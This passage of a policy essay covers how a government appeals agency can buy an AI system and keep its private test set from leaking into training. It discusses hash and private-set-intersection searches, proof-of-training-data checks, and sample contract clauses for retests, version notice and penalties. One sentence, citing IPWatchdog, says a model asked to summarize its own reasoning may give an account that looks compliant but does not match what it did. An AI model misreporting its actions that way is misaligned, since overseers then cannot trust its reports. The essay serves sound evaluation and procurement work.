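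Many more summaries appeared before enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that the large providers' summaries were very hard to find. The team found those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident, so some of the 20 summaries listed as missing may exist. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon among those for which the lab could not find a summary.

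The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Enforcement may improve the summaries, but even a perfect one would describe the data only in general terms, so finding particular appeals requires a search.

### Searching the data without revealing the test

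If the vendor won't hand over its training data, the simplest solution is to compare hashes. The evaluator cuts each appeal into overlapping fragments of, say, 25 words and sends the vendor a hash of each one. The vendor hashes every fragment of the same length in its training data and reports the matches.

Like any exact search, this misses paraphrases, because changing one word changes the hash of every fragment that contains it. If a rewrite changes one word in four at random, the chance that a given fragment stays intact is 0.75²⁵, or less than 1 in 1,000. A 5,000-word appeal would have about four intact fragments, but a 100-word question would probably have none.

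Hashing also does little to protect short or predictable text. Suppose a fragment is a standard sentence giving the tribunal's ruling on an appeal and the date. Ten years of dates and two possible rulings make about 7,300 versions, and a laptop can hash them all in a fraction of a second to see which one matches. Mixing a secret key into the hashes doesn't help, because the vendor needs the same key to hash its own data. When a fragment matches, the vendor can also read the matching text in its own files.

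Private matching, which cryptographers call private set intersection, fixes these leaks. In a common version, each side has a secret number, a for the evaluator and b for the vendor:

1. The evaluator converts each test fragment x to a number H(x), raises it to the power a and sends the result.
2. The vendor raises each of these to the power b and returns them in the same order. It also sends H(y)ᵇ for every fragment y in its training data.
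3. The evaluator raises the vendor's values to the power a. If a test fragment is also in the training data, the two results are equal, because (H(x)ᵃ)ᵇ = (H(x)ᵇ)ᵃ.

The method uses arithmetic that nobody can feasibly reverse to find the secret numbers. The vendor can't check guesses about the evaluator's fragments without knowing the evaluator's secret number, a, and learns only how many fragments the evaluator sent. The evaluator learns which of its fragments matched, but can't read the rest of the data. A limit on the number of fragments keeps the evaluator from using the search to explore what else the vendor trained on.

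Size is a practical problem for pre-training sets. A fine-tuning set of 50,000 appeals with 5,000 words each has about 250 million fragments. At a typical 32 bytes per value, the vendor would have to send 8 gigabytes, which is easy. For a pre-training set of 15 trillion tokens, it would have to send around 480 terabytes.

Private matching finds only exact fragments, and a vendor can still leave out a file. To look for paraphrases, the evaluator needs to compare meanings, which it could do inside a secure enclave that holds both the test and the training data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a similar arrangement for checking training runs, in which a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust runs the checks and the outside verifier holds only hashes of the data and weights. An evaluator could also use such a cluster to search for test items.

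### Proving which data produced the weights

None of these searches can show that the vendor supplied the right files. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, address this with what they call proof-of-training-data. Despite the name, their method is a set of statistical checks, not a mathematical proof. It works like this:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every training item, joins the hashes together with a random number r, and hashes the result to get a seed: s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ r).
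2. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one character of one item would produce a completely different order.
3. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals.
4. Afterward, a verifier receives the data, code and checkpoints. It recomputes the seed, the starting weights and the order.
5. For each checkpoint, the verifier tests a small sample of the data. A model briefly fits the items it has just trained on unusually well, so a genuine checkpoint should show this effect for the items that came right before it.
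6. The verifier retrains any suspicious stretch between two checkpoints and measures how far its weights end up from the reported ones.

With a 1% sample, the new checks used about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, excluding any retraining. The team tried them on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, and tested the fitting effect on Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. The checks detected records that joined two separate training runs, contained invented checkpoints, or listed data that the developer had skipped.

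Secretly adding data is the form of cheating most relevant to contamination, and the checks detect it least well. Sampling the declared data can't reveal undeclared items. Retraining did reveal a 5% addition from a different source in one stretch of the GPT-2 run, but that was about 25 million tokens. The agency's 120 leaked appeals, at 5,000 tokens each, total only 600,000 tokens. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could add a modest amount of data in a few places without being caught.

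Unlike the verifier, an evaluator checking for a leaked test knows which items to look for. It could measure how well each checkpoint fits the 1,000 appeals and look for a sudden improvement. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this, and the evaluator would have to run the check where the vendor couldn't see the appeals.

The method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the training data doesn't exist in advance. It also requires the developer to show the verifier its data, weights and code, and the verifier needs hardware that can repeat parts of the training.

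*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge approach that suits the appeals agency better because it covers the training of an adapter. The vendor commits to its dataset in advance, typically by combining the hashes of all the items into one. It then proves, without revealing the items, that each training step used only items from that dataset and followed the agreed procedure. Together with a private search of the same dataset, this proof could show that no exact copy of a test item was used in the fine-tuning.

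Such a proof takes the starting weights as given, though, and the model may already have been trained on leaked test data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) makes the same point about a developer that trains on private data before starting the recorded training on approved data. A vendor could also include paraphrased appeals in the declared dataset, or synthetic data from a model that had trained on the test.

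Software that writes the record during training is a simpler option. *AIBoMGen* (D'hooge, Volckaert and Sebrechts, 2026) presents a platform that generates a verifiable bill of materials as it trains a model. This should prevent accidental omissions, since nobody has to reconstruct the list later, but the platform can record only the training that happens on it.

### When the vendor has no records

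A reseller usually can't provide these records for the upstream developer's part of the training. It can document its own fine-tuning data, name the parent model and list everything else as unknown. It can also record what it asked the developer and what answers it got.

The upstream developer may be willing to answer a narrow question even if it won't hand over records. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that customers ask suppliers whether a particular component is present, and accept an attestation or an outside assessment. They compare this to a US law requiring federal contractors to certify that they don't use hardware components from three Chinese companies. For the appeals agency, the best version would be a private search that the evaluator runs directly with the developer, so the reseller never handles the test or the data.

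European law gives extra leverage to resellers that build on a general-purpose model. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that the AI Office has opened a channel where these companies can complain about inadequate technical documentation from the model's provider. An agency that only uses the finished system can use a separate public tool, which lets any person or organization report a suspected violation under the AI Office's exclusive authority.

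The agency can also reduce its need for the missing records. If, before anyone writes the test, it obtains the parent model's weights or has a trusted custodian record their hash, the new items can't have been in that model's training data. The evaluator then has to check only what happened afterward. This protects against direct leaks, but not against published rulings that the model may have memorized. The protection also ends when the upstream developer or the host switches to a new model.

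### Trade secrets and copyright

Developers argue that their choice of training data is a competitive advantage. When xAI sued to block California's training data law in December 2025, it called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, and xAI appealed. In July, California argued that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. xAI replied in September that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. The appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, Popular AI reports.

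Copyright is probably a stronger reason for developers not to disclose their training data. A detailed list of sources could help authors and publishers sue, and one stated purpose of the EU summary is to help rights holders enforce their claims. Keeping the record confidential doesn't remove the risk, because a court can order a company to produce it.

A contamination check requires much less disclosure than either law, because the agency only needs to know whether its own test items were in the training data. A signed attestation is the least demanding middle option. Friedman and Leiserson point out that contract law and penalties for false claims to the government give a clear requirement some force, but warn that vague self-attestation gives companies little reason to keep good records.

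The vendor could also keep its full record and deposit only a hash of it with a neutral party at delivery. If a dispute arose, an inspector bound to secrecy could examine the record and use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it since delivery. A copyright plaintiff could demand the list of sources in that record, but the vendor probably has such a list already. Private matching adds very little for a plaintiff to demand, because the evaluator never receives a readable list.

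## Contract terms that follow from the evidence

The appeals agency has the most bargaining power before it picks a vendor, so its testing terms belong in the solicitation, where every bidder has to price them. The sample wording below is in plain language, and a lawyer would need to fit it to the agency's own rules. Standard guidance won't supply much of this wording, at least in defense. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed an imaginary AI program through the Defense Department's main process for buying software and found weak or missing guidance on training data, tracing models, and when retraining is needed.

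### Who owns and holds the test

> The Agency owns the Test Set, including all items, answers, translations and reworded versions, no matter who wrote them or when. The Test Set is Government Data, not Background Data. The Evaluator stores it in sealed Tranches of 1,000 items and opens a Tranche only on the Agency's written order.

Without the first sentence, the evaluator could own the test items and sell them, or the vendor could own them, as OpenAI does with FrontierMath problems. The second sentence keeps a test written before the contract is awarded from falling under GSA's exclusion for background material. GSA's final clause widens "Background Data" to include material that "existed prior to, or was developed independently of" the contract, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

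A vendor that fails will want to check whether the test items were fair. The agency can retire the tranche it used and show it to the vendor's experts under a confidentiality agreement. If the agency can't spare the tranche, a neutral specialist can review the disputed answers instead.

### What the vendor may not do with test items

> The Vendor will not use the Test Set to train, tune or prompt any model, to choose between models, or to create data for those purposes. This ban also covers reworded items and the model's answers to any test item. It applies to the Vendor's affiliates and anyone who receives test items through the Vendor, and it includes accidental use. It lasts until the Agency publishes the items, even if this contract ends first. The Vendor may train only on the files listed in Schedule A.

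A promise not to train on test items is too narrow, because a vendor can also use them to choose between finished models or to write better prompts. The IPWatchdog opinion piece *Seizing the Secret Sauce* similarly argues, about government data in general, that a vendor can learn a lot from usage records and prompt adjustments without training on anything. Schedule A would list the 50,000 old appeals that the agency wants the vendor to use for fine-tuning, so it is clear which files are off limits.

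The ban has to outlast the contract because the vendor's fine-tuning set, with any leaked appeals in it, often does.

Vendors will resist liability for accidental leaks, especially if the agency's own staff posted the items online. A reasonable compromise is to excuse a vendor that can show the items came from the agency or a public source. The agency should keep its right to a retest even then, since an accidental leak raises the score as much as a deliberate one.

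### Logs, scores and practice items

> The Vendor and any host will delete test items as soon as the model has answered them, and will not log, review or copy them. The Agency will tell the Vendor only whether a Version passed or failed. Before the first test, the Agency will give the Vendor 200 practice appeals with answers.

A host may say it must keep logs for security. GSA's final clause leaves some room for this because, as Will reports, it lets security and support providers see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. The agency could let the host keep encrypted logs for 30 days, separate from anything used for training, and require a signed certificate of deletion. But it should then treat that tranche of test data as seen and not reuse it.

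The practice appeals are meant to address the complaint that a result of "fail" alone doesn't show an engineer what to fix. They should never appear in a test. Their format should also vary, because otherwise the vendor may tune its model to a template.

### Priced access to the model

> The Vendor will state a fixed price for each of these options: (a) a test inside a secure enclave; (b) installation on the Agency's computers for ten business days; (c) deposit of the tested weights with a neutral custodian. The Agency may buy any option for any Version during the contract. For each test, the Evaluator will receive the original record of every file the system opened and every page it requested.

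Vendors may cite M-26-04, a White House memorandum on buying language models. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* explains that the memorandum advises agencies to avoid compelling the disclosure of sensitive material such as weights where practicable. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA's June draft went further and said contractors need not disclose weights. A priced option is easier to reconcile with this advice because the vendor sets the price in a competition, and an enclave test doesn't disclose the weights to anyone.

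Nobody knows in year one how large the year-four model will be, so the parties can agree on a formula instead of a price, such as the cloud provider's hourly rate plus a fixed fee for staff time. If the vendor refuses all three options, the agency can fall back on hosted access with token probabilities and budget for more test items.

The last sentence of the term calls for original records because, as IPWatchdog warns, a model asked to summarize its own reasoning may produce an account that looks compliant but doesn't match what it did.

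### Training records as a deliverable

> With each Version, the Vendor will deliver a Provenance Record as a searchable file. The record will list every dataset used in training, with its source, collection dates and hash. It will also name the parent model and any model that generated training data, and give the hash of the finished weights. Where the Vendor doesn't know something, it will write "unknown" and attach the request it sent to the company that has the information.

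The agency should make this record a priced deliverable. *Bridging the AI / Acquisition Divide* (Cooke, Roberts and Arendt, 2023) recommends writing data requirements into the evaluation factors, priced line items and delivery list, as well as the contract clauses. Counting the record toward a bidder's score gives vendors with good records a reason to offer them.

If the vendor considers its sources a trade secret, the agency can accept a deposited hash of the record and a private search for test items instead.

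### Duties that reach an upstream developer

A contract generally binds only the companies that sign it. If an upstream developer has signed a contract with the vendor but not with the agency, the vendor's contract can bind the developer to the agency's terms.

> The Vendor will include the training ban, the deletion duty and the notice duty in its contract with every company that hosts the model or receives test items, and will give the Agency the right to enforce them. If a developer refuses, the Vendor will say so in its bid and attach any signed statement the developer is willing to give.

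How much this achieves depends on how the vendor gets the model:

| Duty | Developer hosts the model | Developer licenses weights to the vendor | Vendor downloads open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not to train on or keep test items | Can bind through the vendor's contract | Rarely needed, because the developer receives no items | Not needed, for the same reason |
| Notice of a new version | Usually the developer's standard notice, which the vendor passes on | The vendor controls when to switch | The vendor controls when to switch |
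| Keeping the old version | Only if the developer agrees to it | The vendor can do it if its license allows | The vendor can do it |
| Training records | Only what the developer agrees to give or the law requires | The same | Only what the developer has published |

PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, called GSA's flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. This seems right, since a developer that lets anyone download its weights has no reason to sign a contract with a company it has no dealings with. The agency loses little by exempting these developers, because they can't train on test items they never receive.

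A signed attestation is the usual substitute for a flow-down. GSA's June draft let contractors choose between passing the duties on and obtaining attestations, according to the law firm PilieroMazza, and the final clause still accepts attestations as evidence of compliance. A developer that has signed nothing owes the agency very little, but the vendor can still promise results. It can agree that no new version will go into service without passing a test, and that the agency can end the contract if no version passes, whatever the developer decides.

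### When the model changes

> A Version is one exact combination of weights, code, system prompt, filters, routing rules, tools and sampling settings. Changing any of these creates a new Version. The Vendor will give notice of every new Version, whether or not it expects accuracy to change.

The definition covers more than the weights because revised instructions, altered safety filters, new search sources and new subcontractors may also invalidate an earlier test, according to TAIRC. But a full test for every small change would be impractical, so the contract should match the test to the change.

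| Change | Notice | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New parent model, new host, or training on any file outside Schedule A | 30 days | Fresh tranche before use |
| Further training on Schedule A files only, or quantization | 15 days | Current tranche again before use |
| System prompt, filters, routing, tools or sampling settings | 5 business days | Current tranche again before use |
| Urgent security fix | Same day | Current tranche again within 10 business days |
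| Routine update to the legal database | Monthly log | None |

Even light training on files outside Schedule A requires a fresh tranche of test items, because leaked items are most likely to turn up in support tickets and logged requests. A vendor that updates its service every week can combine its smaller changes into one version each quarter. A reseller that gets less than 30 days' warning from its developer should have to pass the notice on within two business days.

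The agency also needs the old version:

> The Vendor will keep a working copy of every accepted Version until one year after the Agency stops using it. If a new Version fails, the Vendor will keep running the last accepted Version at the same price until another one passes.

With a frozen copy, the evaluator can run the old and new versions on the same fresh tranche. This compares them more precisely than using two different tranches, because both versions are tested on the same easy and hard cases. Suppose both are about 70% accurate, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of the appeals. With a shared tranche of 1,000 appeals, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.2 points, compared with about 2 points if each version is tested on a different 1,000 appeals.

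Frozen copies are inexpensive to store. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, a model with 405 billion weights would cost about $16 a month to store, although running it costs far more. The main obstacle is an upstream developer that retires its hosted models on a fixed date. In that case, the vendor could promise to run both the old and new versions for 30 days and to let the agency leave without penalty if the replacement fails. The agency should tell the vendor in writing to move the frozen copies to a custodian when the contract ends, because GSA's clause otherwise requires the vendor to delete fine-tuned weights.

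### A five-year schedule

No published figures show how often vendors update systems like this or what an expert-written appeal costs, so the schedule rests on assumptions that each agency should replace with its own:

- The vendor replaces the parent model every nine months and fine-tunes it on Schedule A files in the other quarters.
- One replacement fails its first test, and the agency once suspects a leak.
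- Each appeal takes an hour and a half of expert time at $100 an hour, so a tranche of 1,000 costs $150,000.
- The evaluator tests in an enclave or on the agency's computers, so nobody else sees the items.

The agency starts with six sealed tranches, which cost $900,000.

| Month | Event | Tranche opened | Sealed tranches left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Acceptance test | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | Replacement passes | 2 | 4 |
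| 18 | Replacement passes | 3 | 3 |
| 27 | Replacement fails, and the old version stays | 4 | 2 |
| 29 | Corrected replacement passes | 5 | 1 |
| 36 | Replacement passes | 6 | 0 |
| 40 | Suspected leak | Needs a seventh | None |
| 45 | Replacement | Needs an eighth | None |
| 54 | Replacement | Needs a ninth | None |

The agency uses its last sealed tranche in month 36 and has none left when it suspects a leak four months later. It needs nine tranches in all, at a total cost of $1.35 million. It would need 12 ($1.8 million) if the vendor replaced its model every six months, or seven ($1.05 million) if the vendor replaced it yearly.

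The evaluator reruns the open tranche on each quarterly fine-tune and reports only pass or fail, so the fine-tunes don't use up tranches. The evaluator can use a tranche for at most three tests, and the agency retires it at the first failure. By the earlier formula, reusing a tranche this way widens the margin of error only from 4.3 to 4.9 points.

With ordinary hosted access, the host would see the questions, so the agency would need a fresh tranche for each of the 22 tests over the five years. This would cost $3.3 million, and the agency's six tranches would run out in month 15. If saving test items is the agency's only reason to buy enclave tests or access to the weights, the most it should pay for them is roughly the difference of $1.95 million.

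It is safer, though, to start with three tranches and add one every eight months, using recent cases, than to write all the items at the start. The law may change, and the tribunal may publish rulings on cases the agency has sealed. By year four, a new model could have trained on those rulings. Adding tranches gradually also produces nine in total, with one ready for each scheduled test. However, the reserve is empty between months 45 and 48, so if the month-45 replacement failed, the agency would have to stay on the old version for three months.

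Only a large contract would justify spending even $270,000 a year on testing one system. A smaller agency has to use fewer test items or share them.

### When the agency suspects a leak

> The Agency may order a retest on a fresh Tranche if: (a) a marked test item appears in the system's output or the Vendor's files; (b) the Vendor misses a notice or a Provenance Record; or (c) a new Version scores at least four points higher than the last one and the Vendor cannot explain why. The Agency need not show how or why any leak happened. If the Version passes, the Agency pays for the retest. If it fails, the Vendor pays and has 60 days to supply a Version that passes.

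When two equally accurate versions are tested on different tranches, the four-point trigger would go off by chance about 3% of the time. This is tolerable because a false alarm only leads to another test.

A retest is much easier to enforce than a rule against cheating, which requires the agency to prove intent. The agency would need emails, training logs or witnesses, nearly all under the vendor's control. There may also have been no intent, as when engineers add old support tickets to a fine-tuning set without reading them. A retest requires only a score and a pass mark that both sides agreed on before the contract was awarded.

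It also works well in the original example. A model with 70% true accuracy has about a 91% chance of failing a clean test with a 72% pass mark, whatever its contaminated score was, while a model with 74% true accuracy has about a 7% chance. A vendor with a good model is therefore unlikely to fail, and it can ask for a second tranche at its own expense, in which case the average score counts.

If a model fails the retest, the vendor's best reply is that the new tranche was harder. The evaluator can check this by running a frozen copy from before the suspected leak on both tranches. If that copy's score falls too, the new items are probably harder. If only the newer version's score falls, a leak is the more likely explanation. A retest will miss some contamination, because a fresh tranche that uses the same template or the same published rulings can be just as easy for a contaminated model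 as the old one.

The agency should have to prove more as the remedy gets harsher:

| Remedy | What the agency has to show |
| --- | --- |
| Retest | One of the listed triggers |
| Price reduction | A failed retest |
| Cost of replacing the test items | Items probably reached the vendor or its host; the vendor can then show that the leak began elsewhere |
| Termination for cause | No passing version within 60 days, or a proven breach of the ban |
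| Fraud claim | What people at the vendor knew |

The third row shifts part of the burden to the vendor because the vendor has the records. If that seems too harsh, the shift could apply only when a leaked item carries the file number from the vendor's or host's own copy. The vendor would owe this money even if its model passed the retest, because the agency would still have lost a tranche.

The contract should base the price reduction on an estimate of the agency's actual loss, since courts often refuse to enforce a penalty. Suppose the system handles 20,000 appeals a year and each wrong ruling costs $200 to find and correct. Each percentage point of accuracy is then worth $40,000 a year, so the agency should pay $80,000 a year less for a model that scores 70% instead of 72%.

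Vendors will want a warning before termination. According to Crowell & Moring, GSA's June draft gave them one for breaches of its "unbiased AI principles," with specific written notice, a chance to fix the problem, and confidential disclosure of the government's reasons. The agency would lose little by offering the same here. After a retest on a fresh tranche, the old tranche won't be used for testing again, so the vendor's experts can inspect it.

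The contract should reward vendors that report their own leaks. GSA's final clause requires a contractor to report a material violation within 72 hours. The agency could add that a vendor that meets this deadline and identifies the leaked items pays only to replace those items. Replacing 120 leaked appeals would cost $18,000, instead of $150,000 for all 1,000, and the evaluator could keep using the other 880.

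### An evaluator with other clients

Evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. One that works for the vendor may hope for more work, and one that works for a rival may want the vendor to fail. Some companies that write private tests also sell training data, so they could sell a developer items much like the agency's. Paying an evaluator for each retest can also distort its judgment, because it earns more by finding grounds for suspicion.

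> The Evaluator will disclose all income from AI developers and resellers in the past three years. During this contract and for one year afterward, it will not work for the Vendor, the upstream developer or a competing bidder, and will not sell items based on the Test Set or its template. The Agency alone decides whether to order a retest.

Few organizations can test advanced models well, and many of them have developers as clients. If nobody qualified can accept the full restriction, the agency could settle for disclosure, separate staff, and a second evaluator that checks a random sample of 100 scored answers. If the first evaluator scored 5% of the answers incorrectly, the sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one error.

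### An incumbent that has seen the test

When the contract comes up for renewal, the current vendor may have an unfair advantage. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 items come from a tranche the vendor's host has already seen, and the vendor's model has trained on them. If the model would otherwise be 70% accurate and now recalls every seen item, its expected score rises by 0.20 × 0.30 = 6 points. If training corrects only about a third of the answers it would have missed, as in the experiment with four copies, the gain is about 2 points, which could still decide a close competition.

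The cleanest option is to test all bidders in the same week on a tranche that none of them has seen, then retire that tranche. Losing bidders never sign the contract, so every bidder should sign a short agreement containing the training ban and the deletion duty before its test. If the agency has no sealed tranche left, it can give every bidder all the retired items as practice material and write a new test, even if it is smaller. Mixing old items into the new test to save money would favor the incumbent.

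Some of an incumbent's advantage is legitimate because it comes from learning how the agency works. But IPWatchdog argues that a vendor can also learn an agency's weaknesses in detail from usage records, and that procurement law would treat this as a conflict of interest based on unequal access to information. The article gives no example of this happening. GSA's final clause now defines "government usage context" to cover records that reveal how the government works. A log of when and how an agency tests its system could plausibly qualify. The agency can reduce the information gap by offering all bidders the Schedule A training files and a summary of past error rates.

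### Buyers with little bargaining power

A county benefits office that spends $60,000 a year can't expect a large vendor to negotiate over weights or escrow. It should concentrate on terms that require little of the vendor: the ban on using test items, notice of new versions, and the right to leave without penalty if a version fails. A short contract with an easy exit can make up for weak remedies, because the office doesn't have to prove anything to leave.

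Federal offices can get some protection without negotiating. GSA scheduled its clause to join the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalog of pre-negotiated contracts, in November 2026. According to Will, contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. State and local buyers can copy the wording, but vendors can refuse it.

For testing, TAIRC suggests that smaller agencies share evaluation infrastructure, reuse government-wide resources, limit how they use the system or require the vendor to support testing. Five offices that apply the same benefits law could split the cost of a tranche of test data, paying $30,000 each. But a leak through any one of their vendors would spoil the test for all five.

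An office working alone might afford a test of 300 appeals, for $45,000. But a model with 70% true accuracy would have about a 24% chance of reaching the 72% pass mark by luck, compared with 9% on 1,000 appeals. To bring the risk below 9%, the office would have to raise the pass mark to 74%, which would also fail more models that meet the standard. Alternatively, it could use the system only to sort incoming appeals or find missing documents, where a mistake does less harm and a small test is more acceptable.
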